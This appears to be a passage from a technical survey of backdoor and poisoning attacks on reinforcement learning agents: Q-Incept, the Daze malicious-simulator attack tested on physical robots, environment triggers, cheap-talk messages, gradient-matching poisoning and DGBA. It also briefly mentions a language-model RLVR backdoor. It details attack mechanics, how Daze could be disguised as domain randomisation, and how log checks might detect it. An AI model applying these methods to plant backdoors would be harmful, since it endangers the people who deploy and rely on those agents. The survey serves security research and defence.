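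Agents attacked with Q-Incept kept 100 percent of a clean agent's return in Qbert, 99.3 percent in CAGE-2 and 98.0 percent in Highway Merge. The CAGE-2 figure is rough because its standard deviation is 17 points. The agents did worse in Safety Car, where they kept between 77 and 80 percent in the first version's results, while agents under the other two attacks kept between 81 and 91 percent. A victim who knew what a clean agent should score might notice a loss of that size.

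The attack's success rate drops sharply below a certain poisoning rate. On Qbert, the success rate was 98.3 percent at a poisoning rate of 0.03 percent, about what SleeperNets achieved at that poisoning rate with unlimited rewards, but only 21.1 percent at 0.01 percent. On CAGE-2, the success rate was 100 percent at a poisoning rate of 1.5 percent, 93.2 percent at 1 percent, and about 30 percent at 0.5 percent. SleeperNets and TrojDRL stayed below 6 percent success on CAGE-2 even at a poisoning rate of 2 percent.

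Highway Merge was the hardest environment for every attack, which Rathbun and colleagues attribute to its heavy penalty for crashing and its short training run of 100,000 steps. A poisoning rate of 10 percent there allows at most 10,000 triggered steps, while 0.3 percent of Qbert's 15 million steps allows 45,000. Q-Incept's success rate in Highway Merge also had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so an attacker could not rely on any single run.

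To test whether a poor $\hat{Q}$ was the cause, Rathbun and colleagues gave the attacker a network already fully trained on the task. The attack's success rate in Highway Merge rose from 61.6 to 93.4 percent. This stronger attacker needs access to the original task before the victim's training begins, as the attacker in BadRL does. That access can matter a great deal in a short training run, because the ordinary attacker has little time to learn which moves are good.

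### How much depends on the rewritten action

Rathbun and colleagues also ran Q-Incept on CAGE-2 without step 5. The attacker chose steps and set rewards in the same way but never changed an action. Attack success fell from 93.2 percent to less than 5 percent.

Without action rewriting, the training data contains the target action only where the agent chose it, and the attacker can no longer attach good results to it. In CAGE-2 the target action is to do nothing, which an agent that has learned to defend a network may rarely choose. Because the test removes both the extra examples and the better results, it can't show on its own which of them the attack needs. TrojDRL's failure on CAGE-2 suggests that examples are not enough, since its attacker forced the target action and still reached only 5.6 percent.

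In most environments, Q-Incept rewrote the action in about half of the steps it poisoned. On CAGE-2, that share rose from about 50 to about 87 percent during training. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that good and bad actions differ more in value there, and that the agent chose the good ones more often as it improved, which gave the attacker more good results to relabel.

In some tasks, the greater problem may be a shortage of examples of the target action. Ma and colleagues call action tampering a crucial component of UNIDOOR in tasks with continuous actions, because the target action otherwise occurs too rarely. Q-Incept could supply any number of examples by rewriting actions, but Rathbun and colleagues tested it only with discrete actions. Safety Car naturally has continuous actions, so they divided these into a fixed set of choices.

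### The access that Q-Incept still requires

An attacker using Q-Incept must be able to read and change the stored observations, actions and rewards. The attacker must also run a second learning algorithm alongside the victim's, which takes computing power. On a desktop computer with two high-end graphics cards, training on Qbert ran at 730 steps per second under Q-Incept, 987 under TrojDRL and 1,038 under SleeperNets. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that a victim might detect the extra load, but they expect training the two networks in parallel would reduce the delay.

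The CAGE-2 experiment also let the attacker add an input to the victim's network, which few real attackers could do. Rathbun and colleagues added a trigger bit to the end of the 52-bit observation, and this bit was always 0 in ordinary play. An attacker who can only edit existing data would have to build a trigger from the original 52 bits.

Rathbun and colleagues did not test a version that rewrites actions but not rewards. In the single-decision task, relabelling the ordinary action as the target would only tie the two actions, each with a return of 99. An attacker could break the tie by swapping the two labels, so that the target action's true return of 0 appeared under the ordinary action. This would resemble Liu and Lai's exchange attack, but the attacker would swap labels in the stored data, not actions in the environment.

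An attacker who rewrites stored actions would not need to change any rewards, but would still have to tell good steps from bad ones. Q-Incept does this by reading the victim's rewards. An attacker who had a network trained on the same task, as in the Highway Merge test, could tell them apart from the observations and actions alone.

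## Can a malicious simulator implant a backdoor without reading or changing rewards?

In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues present Daze, an attack that lets a simulator's developer implant a backdoor without seeing or changing rewards. If the agent doesn't take the target action when the trigger appears, the simulator executes random actions for a few steps. The agent then performs badly, so the victim's own code gives it low rewards. PPO agents trained in the altered simulators took the target action in 92 to 99.9 percent of tests with the trigger and performed close to normal without it.

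### Earlier attacks through the environment

Most early attacks that steered an agent by altering its environment required a full model of the environment or knowledge of the learning algorithm. *Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022) presents an attack that requires neither. The attacker changes only the environment's settings, such as the height of the terrain in a grid world or the wind in LunarLander, a game about landing a spaceship between two flags. The attacker sees the agent's states and actions but not its rewards.

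Every so often during training, a neural network condenses the agent's recent behaviour into a list of numbers, $z$. A second program, itself a reinforcement learning agent, uses $z$ to choose the next change to the settings. It tries to minimise the cost

$$c = (1-\omega)\,\Delta(z, z^*) + \omega\,\Delta(e, e_0)$$

The first term measures how far the victim's behaviour is from the attacker's target, $z^*$. The second measures how far the settings $e$ have moved from their original values $e_0$. The weight $\omega$ sets how much the attacker cares about keeping the changes small.

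In LunarLander, the attacker wanted the ship to hover beside the right-hand flag and never land. DQN agents matched this behaviour almost exactly after two rounds of changes to the wind, and PPO agents passed 90 percent similarity after three. The changes were large, at least in the grid world, where the terrain changed by 40 to 54 percent of the maximum possible. The attacker also had to practise on other agents beforehand, which took about 23 hours of computing for the grid world.

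This is policy replacement, because the attack has no trigger. A ship that never lands would fail the victim's first test.

In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) planted triggers through the environment. They focused on "in-distribution" triggers, which are patterns that can occur naturally in the task. An attacker can activate such a trigger after deployment by arranging objects in the agent's surroundings, without access to the signal between the sensor and the network. The table lists their four environments and the share of backdoored agents that reached 95 percent success on the attacker's task.

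| Environment | Trigger | Behaviour with the trigger | Agents that learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | All observation values multiplied or shifted | Walk into lava | 53.8% |
| Randomized LavaWorld | Lava squares in a particular shape, such as a cross | Walk into that lava | 13.4% |
| Colorful Memory | A particular sequence of wall colours | Go to the wrong object | 67.2% |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | Two moving blocks that stay at fixed angles to the robot | Drive to the hazard, not the goal | 99.6% |

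Only LavaWorld's trigger uses altered values that never occur in ordinary play. Every clean agent mastered Randomized LavaWorld, so the backdoor result there suggests that a natural trigger can be hard to learn.

All four attacks also changed the rewards. In Modified Safety Gymnasium, for example, the attacker swapped the rewards for the goal and the hazard. Ashcraft and colleagues write that a changed reward function "seems to be mandatory". They assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process. In the three grid tasks, they poisoned two of every ten copies of the environment, a far larger share than Daze requires.

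Rathbun and colleagues describe Daze as the "first and only reward-free backdoor attack" in deep reinforcement learning, but an earlier attack by Liu and colleagues doesn't touch the victim's rewards either. In that attack, the attacker supplies an opponent that makes a short sequence of moves as the trigger. If the victim replies the way the attacker wants, the opponent switches to a second policy and loses on purpose. Liu and colleagues trained this policy to lose quickly even against a player who is trying not to win. The opponent returns to normal play once it has lost a set amount.

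With the trigger in 3 percent of the training data, the attack's success rate peaked above 90 percent, and the victim's return fell by 80 percent. But the opponent tracks its own reward, and in a competitive game its losses indicate the victim's gains. Daze has no such signal, and it also works in tasks with only one agent.

### How the altered simulator responds to an action

A general-purpose simulator may serve many tasks, so the Daze attacker does not know what the victim wants the agent to do. The attacker also can't query the victim's policy. Each time the agent sends an action, the altered simulator runs one of three routines:

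1. In an ordinary step, the simulator executes the agent's action and returns the next state. With probability $\beta$, the poisoning rate, it adds the trigger to that state first.
2. If the last state carried the trigger and the agent chose the target action, the simulator executes nothing. It returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent chooses again. Rathbun and colleagues call this a null transition.
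3. If the agent chose any other action, it becomes "dazed". The simulator ignores its choices and executes random actions for several steps, adding a second pattern to the states it returns until the last of these steps.

The target action therefore does no harm during training. For example, if the target action in a driving task is to accelerate into a junction, an agent that selects that action when it sees the trigger stays where it was and then continues driving normally.

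The number of random steps depends on how wrong the agent's action was. In a game with separate buttons, every wrong action has an error of 1 and leads to $k$ random steps, where $k$ is a constant set by the attacker. Rathbun and colleagues used $k = 8$. For continuous actions, they multiply $k$ by the distance between the agent's action and the target, and round up. An action at a distance of 0.5 leads to four random steps, and one at a distance of 0.2 leads to two. This gives the agent a reason to move closer to the target even before reaching it.

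The second pattern protects performance on the ordinary task by letting the network learn separately that dazed states are bad. Without it, the agent would see ordinary states in which its actions had random effects, and might learn the wrong things about them.

### Why the target action becomes the best choice

Suppose a robot has four actions. "Forward" always earns a reward of 1 and the other three earn nothing. The task never ends, and the discount factor is 0.9. A trained agent always goes forward, so every ordinary state is worth

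$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 10$$

The attacker's target action is "reverse". When the trigger appears and the agent chooses "reverse", the robot doesn't move and earns 0. The ordinary state then returns and the agent goes forward as usual. Choosing "reverse" is therefore worth $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$.

If the agent chooses "forward" instead, the simulator executes eight random actions, each of which earns 0.25 on average. The choice is worth

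$$0.25\,(1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^7) + 0.9^8 \times 10 \approx 1.42 + 4.30 \approx 5.7$$

The agent learns to choose "reverse" whenever it sees the trigger. After deployment nobody cancels the action, and the robot reverses.

One random step may not be enough. In the same example with $k = 1$, ignoring the trigger is worth $0.25 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.25$, more than the 9 from obeying it, because obeying wastes a step. With $k = 2$, ignoring the trigger is worth about 8.6, so the attack works again.

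The pattern was similar in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, attack success rose from 40 percent with $k = 1$ to 70 percent with $k = 4$, 92 percent with $k = 8$ and 96 percent with $k = 16$. Doubling the poisoning rate to 2 percent, which adds more triggers, lowered attack success at every value of $k$, and with $k = 16$ the agents also lost about a third of their normal return.

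### The assumption and the two theorems

Daze depends on the fact that random actions are usually worse than the agent's own. Rathbun and colleagues call a policy "reasonable" if, in every state,

$$V_\pi(s) > \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \mathcal{U}(A)}\left[Q_\pi(s, a')\right]$$

The right-hand side is the average value of an action picked uniformly at random. They assume that for any policy that fails this test, some reasonable policy has a higher value in every state. Acting at random is therefore never part of an optimal policy.

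Under this assumption, they prove that an optimal policy for $M'$, an idealised version of the falsified task, always takes the target action in triggered states. They also prove that such a policy is optimal in the ordinary states of the original task, $M$.

The proof compares the two tasks. In the idealised $M'$, the target action has the same result as the action the agent would have chosen without the trigger. An agent that always obeys the trigger can therefore earn as much reward as the best agent in $M$. No agent in $M'$ can earn more, because the attack only takes control away. An agent that sometimes ignores the trigger must act at random for some steps, so by the assumption it earns less. Every optimal agent must then always obey the trigger. Such an agent never becomes dazed, so in ordinary states it faces the original task.

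Taken literally, the assumption rules out many familiar tasks. In Breakout, for example, moving left, moving right and standing still may all be equally good while the ball is near the top of the screen, so a random choice does no harm. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the theorems are still likely to hold if the agent can later reach a state where random actions do harm. Dazing the agent for several steps makes reaching such a state more likely.

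The real simulator also differs from the idealised task in ways that matter to the agent:

- The null transition takes up a step. In the example above, obeying would be worth 10 in the idealised task but is worth 9 in practice, so the theorems alone cannot guarantee success for a small $k$.
- The victim's code may give a reward for the null transition. If it pays a robot for every step it stays upright, obeying the trigger earns a little extra. If it charges for every step that passes, obeying costs a little.
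- The idealised task computes rewards from the actions that the simulator executes. The victim's code knows only which action the agent chose, and the difference matters in tasks where the reward depends directly on the action.

None of these need stop the attack if the random steps do enough damage.

### Why the limit on action-only attacks does not apply

Daze does not read or change rewards. It works mostly by controlling which actions take effect. Rangi and colleagues proved that such control cannot always replace the agent's policy with a target policy, but their proof assumes that the attacker never interferes when the agent follows the target policy.

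The Daze attacker interferes whichever action the agent chooses. In the single-decision task from the discussion of capped rewards, the ordinary action was worth 99 and the target action ended the episode with no reward. Under Daze, an agent that chooses the target action returns to the ordinary state, takes the ordinary action and receives $0.99 \times 99 \approx 98$. If the agent ignores the trigger, the simulator picks one of the two actions at random, which is worth $0.5 \times 99 = 49.5$ on average. Choosing the target action is therefore worth about twice as much as ignoring the trigger, although no reward is false.

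Because Daze plants a backdoor, the attacker needs to interfere only in triggered states and the dazed steps that follow. These dazed steps become rarer as the agent learns. In Qbert, triggers appeared in 0.3 percent of training steps, and the agent was dazed in 0.12 percent. If each ignored trigger led to eight dazed steps, the agent ignored about one trigger in twenty over the whole run.

The null transition is also why the attacker needs no knowledge of the task. In Liu and Lai's exchange attack, the attacker must know the best action, and in Q-Incept, by Rathbun and colleagues, the attacker finds good actions by reading rewards. The Daze attacker returns the ordinary state and lets the agent choose a good action itself.

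Beyond swapping one action for another, the attacker must be able to mark the states the agent sees and stop the simulation from advancing for a step. A simulator's developer can do both.

### Results in simulation

The first table covers tasks with continuous actions. Half Cheetah, Hopper and Reacher are standard MuJoCo tasks with a running robot, a hopping robot and a robot arm. Intersection and Waiter are image-based tasks that Rathbun and colleagues built in PyBullet. The poisoning rate was 1 percent for every task, and the results are averages over five training runs. An action counts as a success if each of its components is within 0.2 of the target.

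| Task | Daze | TrojDRL-C | SleeperNets-C | Benign return, Daze | Return of a clean agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 393 | 441 |

The second table gives attack success on four Atari games at a poisoning rate of 0.3 percent. The other three attacks had full access to the agent's rewards.

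| Game | Target action | Daze | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | Move right | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 88.2% |
| Frogger | Move down | 99.9% | 99.2% | 100% | 95.7% |
| Pacman | Do nothing | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% |
| Breakout | Do nothing | 97.6% | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |

In the Atari games, Daze comes within three percentage points of attacks that can read and change rewards. Agents trained with Daze scored about as well as clean ones. Most of the differences in benign return between Daze and the earlier attacks are smaller than the spread between runs, and in Breakout both TrojDRL and SleeperNets had higher averages, although Rathbun and colleagues write that Daze greatly outperformed the earlier attacks on this measure.

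The large lead in the continuous tasks is harder to interpret. Rathbun and colleagues adapted TrojDRL and SleeperNets to continuous actions (the versions marked "C") by making the false reward depend on the distance from the target. They suggest that reward attacks may need better adaptations than this. A success rate of zero in Reacher is probably due more to the adaptation than to any weakness of reward access. The comparison also omits UNIDOOR, which Ma and colleagues had already tested on continuous tasks.

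In the three MuJoCo tasks, Rathbun and colleagues used an artificial trigger. They added an extra number to the end of the agent's observation to mark triggered and dazed states. No real robot has a sensor for that number, and a victim might wonder why the simulator returns it. These results show that altered dynamics can teach an agent to respond to a perfectly clear signal, but not that the agent would notice a realistic one.

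TrojDRL and SleeperNets could also use false rewards of any size. A cap on rewards would remove this advantage but would not affect Daze. However, Daze disturbs more of the training than its poisoning rate indicates. In Half Cheetah, the agent was dazed in 2 percent of steps, on top of the 1 percent that carried the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues found that the other attacks did no better at higher poisoning rates.

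The Atari results provide little evidence about who could carry out the attack, because the developer of a malicious emulator could falsify the score directly. They are useful only for testing how well Daze works when the attacker cannot do that.

Daze also worked with other learning algorithms. Against TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions, its success rate was at least 99.5 percent in all three MuJoCo tasks. Rathbun and colleagues think this is because TD3, like DQN, uses its own estimate of the next state's value. Once TD3 has learned that dazed states are bad, it immediately lowers its value estimate for any action that leads to one, whereas PPO relies more on the noisy rewards that follow. But Daze was less successful against DQN in one of two games, Breakout, where its success rate was 74.1 percent at a poisoning rate of 0.3 percent, with large differences between runs, and 90.1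 percent at a poisoning rate of 1 percent.

### From the simulator to real robots

Intersection and Waiter use triggers that an attacker could build. In Intersection, a small wheeled robot called a Turtlebot must wait for a second robot to pass before it crosses a junction. The target action is to accelerate. In Waiter, a Fetch robot carries a ball on a plate to a table three metres away, and the target action is to accelerate while turning left. Both robots observe their surroundings through a depth camera. The trigger is a plus-shaped object in front of the camera, and the simulator varied its size and position slightly during training.

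Rathbun and colleagues then ran the poisoned policies on real robots and hung a plus-shaped piece of foam from the ceiling. Without the foam, the Turtlebot waited and crossed safely, and the Fetch robot delivered the ball. With it, the Turtlebot drove into another robot, and the Fetch robot spun to the left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. Rathbun and colleagues know of no earlier case in which a reinforcement learning backdoor worked on a physical robot.

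The hardware evidence consists of videos, plus speeds recorded in a few runs. There is no success rate for the real robots to compare with the 92 and 93 percent in simulation. The real rooms were also close copies of the simulated ones, with similar dimensions and plain walls on every side.

In these tests, the attacker needs write access to the simulator during training and, after deployment, the ability to hang an object where the robot will see it. The attacker never needs to break into the victim's computer or the robot.

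They also show a limit on how general the attack can be. The target action was $[1, 1]$ in both tasks. For the Turtlebot, these numbers are the left and right wheel speeds, so the robot drives straight ahead. For the Fetch robot, they are the forward and turning speeds, so it spins. A developer who knows nothing about the victim's task can still teach an agent to output $[1, 1]$, but cannot know what will happen as a result. To cause a particular accident, the attacker must at least know the kind of robot and how its software encodes actions.

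### What the victim's reward code and logs could show

Checks that catch false rewards do not detect Daze, because the victim's own code computes every reward. The rewards therefore lie within the normal range, and a victim who recomputes them from the recorded states will get the same numbers. The evidence of the attack is in how the agent's actions relate to the states that follow.

Null transitions leave the clearest trace. In Intersection, the progress reward is the robot's previous distance from the goal minus its current distance. After a null transition the two distances are equal, so the progress reward is exactly zero. A waiting robot also gets zero, so a zero reward doesn't prove there was an attack. But the reward code must also read the positions of both robots. If the victim logs these along with the robots' speeds, the log will contain steps in which a robot with nonzero speed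 didn't change position and the other robot froze as well. The agent receives only camera images, so the reward code's inputs are better evidence of the attack than the agent's observations.

Dazed steps are easier to explain away. If the agent commands both wheels forward and the simulator executes a random action, the robot may turn instead. A log of commands and positions would show the mismatch, but inertia or simulated wheel slip could explain a single odd movement. Eight in a row would be more suspicious. The victim could use the recorded data to train a model that predicts each state from the previous state and action, then look at the steps where the prediction is furthest off. The model should learn the normal behaviour well because the simulator behaves normally in the great majority of steps.

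The reward code's inputs determine whether it can detect a mismatch between the action the agent chose and the one the simulator executed. Some tasks penalize large movements to save energy or protect the motors. If the code calculates this penalty from the chosen action, it receives no information about the executed one. If it uses motor forces returned by the simulator, the attacker has to either reveal the random action or falsify the forces. Falsified forces would change the reward indirectly and might contradict the robot's motion.

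An attacker can also give the victim an innocent explanation for the mismatch. Developers often add random disturbances to a simulator so that the trained robot can cope with real-world noise, a method called domain randomisation. Rathbun and colleagues point out that a malicious developer could present the random actions, the trigger and the daze pattern as domain randomisation. The victim would then expect some actions to fail. It would still be suspicious that they fail many times in a row after one particular pattern, unless the agent has chosen one particular action.

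Finding that link by hand is unrealistic. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, two million steps of training in Hopper contain about 20,000 triggered steps and 6,000 dazed ones, and developers of real robots may run hundreds or thousands of simulations at once. An automatic search is possible only if the victim has kept the chosen actions and returned states for every step, so it can't be done if the training program records only rewards and episode lengths.

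## Is control of the observations alone enough?

An attacker who adds a trigger to randomly chosen observations and changes nothing else should not be able to implant a backdoor, because the trigger doesn't change which action is best. Some attacks have succeeded by changing only observations, but the attackers also needed knowledge they could not get from write access alone. For example, one attacker needed a copy of the victim's training setup, and another needed read access to the victim's network.

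### Why a randomly placed trigger teaches nothing

In the Breakout example used for BadRL, the ball is falling to the left of the paddle, and moving left is worth 6 points while moving right is worth 2. The attacker wants the agent to move right and draws a small square in the corner of the frame. The square doesn't change the ball, the paddle or the scoring, so the two moves are still worth 6 and 2 points.

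The same holds for any state $s$ and action $a$. Let $M'$ be the task with randomly placed triggers, $M$ the original task, and $Q^*$ and $V^*$ the values under the best policy. Then

$$Q^*_{M'}(\delta(s),a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^*_M(s') = Q^*_M(s,a)$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the average reward for the action. The best action in a triggered state is therefore the ordinary one. The next state may carry the trigger too, but its value is the same with or without it. In their paper on inception attacks, Rathbun and colleagues write the condition on transitions formally. If an action leads to a state half the time and the poisoning rate is 1 percent, the agent reaches the plain version with probability 0.495 and the triggered version with probability 0.005. The total is still one half.

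A higher poisoning rate would not help the attacker. Every extra triggered frame is another example in which the trigger square makes no difference, so the network should learn to ignore it. TrojDRL and SleeperNets avoid this problem by changing the reward $R$, while Daze, by Rathbun and colleagues, changes transitions as well as observations.

The argument depends on four assumptions, and an attack could succeed where one of them fails:

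- The trigger hides nothing important. If it covered the ball, different states would look alike, and the agent would have to choose one action for all of them.
- The attacker ignores what the agent did and how it turned out. An attacker who waits until the episode ends could instead mark only the steps where the target action happened to go well or another action went badly.
- Later observations are accurate. If the agent ignored the trigger, an attacker who can see its actions could falsify the next few frames, so that it played badly and earned low but genuine rewards.
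- The network learns the true values. In practice, training a network on one observation also changes its output for others.

### Choosing where the trigger appears

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an attacker can gain by knowing which action goes with each observation. In behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning, a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions without using rewards. The expert was a trained PPO agent in the Car Racing game, and the attacker's target action was "gas". The attacker added a 3-by-3-pixel red patch to some of the frames in which the expert had chosen gas, but did not change the recorded actions.

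The attack worked with only 5 percent of the gas frames poisoned, or 2.31 percent of the data. The trained network chose gas in about 96 percent of frames with the patch, compared with a baseline of 31 percent, and its score without the patch was almost unchanged. The attacker patched only gas frames, so the patch always coincided with gas. On random frames it would have done so only about 46 percent of the time, because the two poisoning figures imply that gas frames made up about that share of the data.

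The same edit would probably affect a reinforcement learning agent less. If every triggered frame is paired with the target action, PPO's critic can learn to predict the return from that action, so the advantage ends up near zero. The attacker also needs triggered examples of other actions that lead to worse results, and to find them, the attacker must be able to read the rewards or know the task well.

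A trigger that hides the state could work with less access. Suppose it covers the whole Breakout screen, and the attacker shows it during training only when the ball is about to land to the right of the paddle. Moving right is then the best response to the trigger, even for an agent that learns perfectly. After deployment, the attacker can show the trigger when the ball is on the left. The attacker needs to understand the game but does not have to read the agent's actions or rewards. However, a victim who looked at the training frames could easily notice the covered screens. A small square in the corner would be less conspicuous, but the agent could still see the ball and would not need to rely on the square.

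### Messages that contain nothing the agent needs

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, gave an attacker even less control over observations. The attacker can only append a few numbers, called a message, to each observation. The message must be a deterministic function of the current state, and that function stays the same throughout a training run. The attacker cannot hide any of the true observation, change the rewards or the environment's dynamics, or see the victim's actions or network weights. Lu and colleagues compare this with renting an interactive billboard that self-driving cars will pass, or placing market orders too far from the current price to matter.

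Two proven results support the argument above. First, if the victim stores its policy in a table with a separate entry for each combination of state and message, the attacker cannot influence what the victim learns. Each state always comes with the same message, so the victim updates one entry per state, as it would with any other message. The proof assumes that the victim's initial policy does not depend on the message. Second, a victim whose learning algorithm is guaranteed to find the best policy still finds it and earns the same return, although the messages may slow its learning.

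A neural network lacks this protection because its weights affect its output in many states at once. Lu and colleagues evolved messages that kept PPO agents from learning their tasks properly. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the messages made updates from early in an episode interfere with updates from later in the episode.

The two proofs also do not rule out an attack after training, since they cover only the messages that the victim has seen. At test time, the attacker switches to a second function and sends messages that the victim may never have received in those states. Training has not taught the victim how to respond to these combinations, so the attacker might be able to control even an agent that learned its task perfectly. By contrast, an agent that sees a randomly placed trigger during training learns that the ordinary action is still best.

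### How the attacker learns the messages

To control the victim at test time, the attacker trains two networks together. One produces the messages during the victim's training, and the other produces them afterwards. The second network also receives the attacker's current goal, such as a point that a robot arm should reach. Each round of the search works as follows:

1. The attacker makes many copies of the two networks and adds random noise to their weights.
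2. For each pair, the attacker trains a new victim from scratch with PPO. The victim receives the first network's messages and its own true rewards.
3. The attacker switches to the second network's messages and measures how well the trained victim serves the attacker's goal.
4. The attacker moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well.

This method is called evolution strategies. It needs only the final scores, from which it estimates the direction of improvement:

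$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}\left[F(x+\sigma\epsilon)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,F(x+\sigma\epsilon)\right]$$

Here $x$ stands for the weights of the attacker's networks, $\epsilon$ for the random noise, $\sigma$ for its size and $F$ for the score. The attacker doesn't have to calculate how each message changed the victim's weights over thousands of updates, but the search requires training many victims. For Cartpole, Lu and colleagues trained about 8.4 million PPO agents, which took two hours on four graphics cards. The longest search, for test-time control in Reacher, took 20 hours.

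They tested this control on three simple tasks:

| Task | What the victim learns | What the attacker makes it do | Numbers in the true observation | Numbers in the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Balance a pole on a cart | Move the cart to a chosen point | 4 | 2 |
| Pendulum | Swing a pole upright | Hold the pole at a chosen angle | 3 | 2 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a blue circle | Move the arm to a different point | 10 | 4 |

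In all three tasks, the attacker did nearly as well as an agent that Lu and colleagues trained directly on the attacker's goal and gave full control of the actions. The attacker had no access to the victims' weights and could not practise on the victims used in the test. In Pendulum, ten victims trained with the evolved messages responded to a given message in almost the same way, which explains how the attacker could control a new one. But when Reacher victims had trained with messages from a random function instead, even an attacker who could practise on the finished victim did not gain full control.

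Although the attacker never sees the victim's weights, the search requires detailed knowledge of how the victim trains. The simulated victims had the same task, rewards, learning algorithm, network size and settings as the victims in the final test. The results therefore show that an attacker can control a new agent trained with a known set-up, but they don't show whether the same messages would work on an agent trained differently.

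The attack also uses more of the observation than an ordinary backdoor does. The message makes up 29 to 40 percent of the numbers the victim receives, and the attacker sends one at every training step. After deployment, the attacker must keep reading the state and calculating new messages. In this respect, it resembles a test-time attack more than a backdoor with one fixed trigger.

### Small changes that redirect learning

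A false observation can change what an agent learns even if every reward is true. DQN's target for an action includes the network's estimate of the next observation's value, so an attacker who alters that observation can change the target.

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, used this weakness against a DQN agent learning Pong. Their attacker could change the pixels of each frame but not the score. Before the attack, the attacker trained a separate network to lose. During the victim's training, the attacker trained a replica of the victim's network and altered each new frame so that the replica chose the move the losing network would make. This can work because networks that learn the same task often make the same mistakes. In a separate test, more than 70 percent of the alterations that fooled one network also fooled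 another with different weights.

The victim soon fell behind an unattacked agent and kept losing. But the attacker altered frames throughout the test, so the scores do not show how much of the damage the victim had learned and how much came from the false frames it was seeing at the time. The attack also has no trigger, so it is closer to policy replacement than to a backdoor. The attacker had to know the victim's reward function and observation format, although Behzadan and Munir suggest that an attacker could estimate the reward function from the victim's behaviour.

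Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Execute Order 66*, did plant a backdoor by changing only training observations. Their attacker makes tiny changes to the pixels so that the victim's ordinary PPO update also teaches it the target action. Let $g_{\text{train}}$ be the gradient that the victim calculates from the altered data, and $g_{\text{adv}}$ the gradient that would teach it to take the target action when the trigger is present. The attacker chooses the pixel changes to minimise

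$$1 - \frac{g_{\text{train}} \cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{|g_{\text{train}}|\,|g_{\text{adv}}|}$$

This is 0 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. When they nearly align, a small update that improves the agent on its training data also strengthens the backdoor. The altered frames need not contain the trigger, so a poisoning rate that counts only trigger insertions could be zero.

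In Breakout, the trigger was a translucent pattern of vertical lines over a quarter of the screen. The attacker changed 5 percent of the training frames, by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. When the trigger was present, the agents chose the target action with an average probability of 97 to 99.5 percent, depending on the action. The attack also worked in Seaquest, but it lowered the agents' ordinary scores more than in Breakout.

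Foley and colleagues' attacker does not control the policy or the rewards, but it must read the victim's current weights to calculate the gradients. It must also read the actions and rewards that enter the PPO update. PPO discards its data after each round, so the attacker has to repeat the calculation for every new batch. The attack failed without access to the victim's weights. When Foley and colleagues calculated the changes on a separate Breakout agent and altered all of the victim's training frames, the victim's probability of choosing the target action was zero for each of the four actions they tried.

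### Control of only part of the observation

What an attacker can do depends on how much control it has over the observations. When Lu and colleagues let their attacker add numbers to the true observation's values instead of appending a message, it could make different states look alike and did far more harm. When the attacker could alter only the Cartpole measurements that the agent doesn't need, the effect was similar to appending a message. In language-model training, where the observation is a prompt, *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a backdoor planted through training prompts alone, but choosing a prompt can also determine what is rewarded.

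The attacker in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* controls a robot's camera image but not its other sensors. The attack, called DGBA, targets a TurtleBot3 that navigates with a camera and a laser scanner. The trigger is a printed patch on the floor that covers about 4 percent of the camera image and leaves the scanner's 36 distance readings unchanged.

The same patch can therefore appear alongside very different scanner readings. According to the paper, this makes a fixed trigger unreliable, because the network may learn to respond to the patch only together with the readings present during training. DGBA instead uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce many versions of the patch from the camera image. The robot learns to respond to all of these versions, and the attacker prints one.

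The paper supports this with an inequality in which the attack's error varies less across scanner readings with variable triggers than with a fixed one. This cannot hold for every fixed trigger, since a patch that always made the robot act as the attacker intended would have zero error whatever the scanner detected. Variable patches might also help by preparing the network for changes in lighting and viewing angle.

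The robot's policy was trained in simulation with PPO or the related algorithm TRPO, and the attacks were then tested on the real robot. Each of the four attacks poisoned 5 percent of the training steps. Normal success is the share of patch-free trials in which the robot reached its goal without a collision.

| Attack | Attack success, PPO | Normal success, PPO | Attack success, TRPO | Normal success, TRPO |
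|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.1% | – | 93.4% |
| TrojDRL | 34.5% | 85.6% | 43.9% | 82.5% |
| BadRL | 57.0% | 87.3% | 46.5% | 88.2% |
| SleeperNets | 21.3% | 88.7% | 11.9% | 87.9% |
| DGBA | 83.5% | 89.1% | 76.3% | 90.7% |

DGBA's attack success against PPO fell to 43.4 percent when it used a single fixed patch. This suggests that variable triggers help, but it doesn't show that the scanner is the reason, because they might help just as much against a robot with only a camera. Attack success also fell to 51.6 percent when the attacker poisoned random steps instead of those with the largest advantages, positive or negative. Finding those steps requires read access to the victim's advantage estimates.

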